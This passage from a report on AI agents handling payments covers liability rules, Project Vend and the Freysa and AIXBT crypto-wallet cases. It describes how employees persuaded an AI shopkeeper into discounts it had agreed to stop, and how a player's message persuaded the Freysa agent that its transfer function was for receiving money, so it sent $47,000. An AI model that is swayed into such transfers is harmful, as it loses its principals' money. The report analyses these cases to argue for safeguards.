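American consumers may have a weak claim in both cases. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, protects people against unauthorised transfers. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave another person access to the account and that person exceeded their authority. Agentic Payment Research's *Regulation and Compliance* argues that this already applies to AI agents, which would leave the loss with the consumer. Backbase, which sells banking software, calls the question unresolved. The rule refers to a "person", so a court or regulator may have to decide whether software counts as one.

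In March 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority promised to consider whether agent payments need new or different rules. Payment Expert (2026) describes this as a notable step for a regulator that had preferred to apply existing rules to new technology. The same month, the Competition and Markets Authority confirmed that consumer law, which it enforces, applies to purchases by AI agents. This law helps a customer whose agent bought from a dishonest but traceable shop, but does little for one whose money went to a criminal nobody can find.

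The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might follow Britain's reimbursement rule for authorised payment scams, after which fraud losses fell by about a fifth. It warns that payment firms' total liability could be large because agents can make many payments quickly. It advises these firms to consider contracts that share the cost with agent developers.

Such contracts would give developers a financial reason to improve their agents. Payment firms can freeze a criminal's account, but they can't retrain the model that the criminal's email deceived. Although users can set a low budget, most can't judge how well an agent resists manipulation.

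### Customers who talked a shopkeeper into discounts

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In this experiment, called Project Vend, the model chose the stock, set prices and talked with customers over the office messaging system. Employees persuaded it to hand out discount codes and to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube.

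One employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were staff. The model agreed and said it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Some of that loss came from pricing metal cubes below what the model had paid for them, rather than from persuasion.

In a second phase, Anthropic added another AI agent as the shopkeeper's manager. The number of discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds, so customers were still getting money out of the shop in other ways. A fixed limit on the total value of discounts, refunds and free items would have covered all of these, much like the cap on OpenAI's imagined refund clerk.

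Project Vend is a poor guide to how much a current agent would lose, because the shop's customers were friendly employees who enjoyed testing it and the model was older than those now on sale. But the employees used ordinary requests and appeals to fairness rather than technical tricks, and the model went back to giving discounts after deciding to stop.

### Agents with cryptocurrency wallets

Freysa was an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet and had instructions never to send the money to anyone. Its creators ran it as a public game in November 2024. Players paid a fee for each message, and most of the fee went into the prize. The first 481 messages failed. In the 482nd, a player told the agent that a new session had begun and that its function for approving transfers was for receiving money, then offered to donate $100. The agent tried to accept the donation by using the function,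 which sent the player about $47,000.

The success rate was roughly 0.2 percent per message, but one success emptied the wallet. The agent's only protection was an instruction to the model, and the winning message changed how the model interpreted it. A spending limit in ordinary software would have stopped the transfer regardless of how the agent understood the function. The rising prize also gave players more reason to keep trying, while a $50 limit would have given them very little.

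In March 2025, an attacker took about $106,000 from a wallet connected to AIXBT, an AI agent that posted about cryptocurrency. The attacker gained access to the dashboard the agent's operators used to control it, and the agent then sent the money. This was closer to a stolen password than to a scam, so a model better at resisting persuasion might not have prevented the loss.

Cases like these show that someone can persuade an agent to hand over money, but not how often this happens. Freysa is unusual because anyone could count the failed attempts as well as the successful one. Most reports describe only a loss and omit how many similar agents received the same message and ignored it.

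Public cases also come disproportionately from cryptocurrency, where anyone can see a transfer on a shared ledger. A company whose agent pays a false invoice has little reason to announce it and may not find out until the real supplier complains. Card networks could produce better figures, because AP2 allows a payment to carry a signal that an AI agent was involved. A network could compare how often customers dispute those payments with how often they dispute payments they made themselves.
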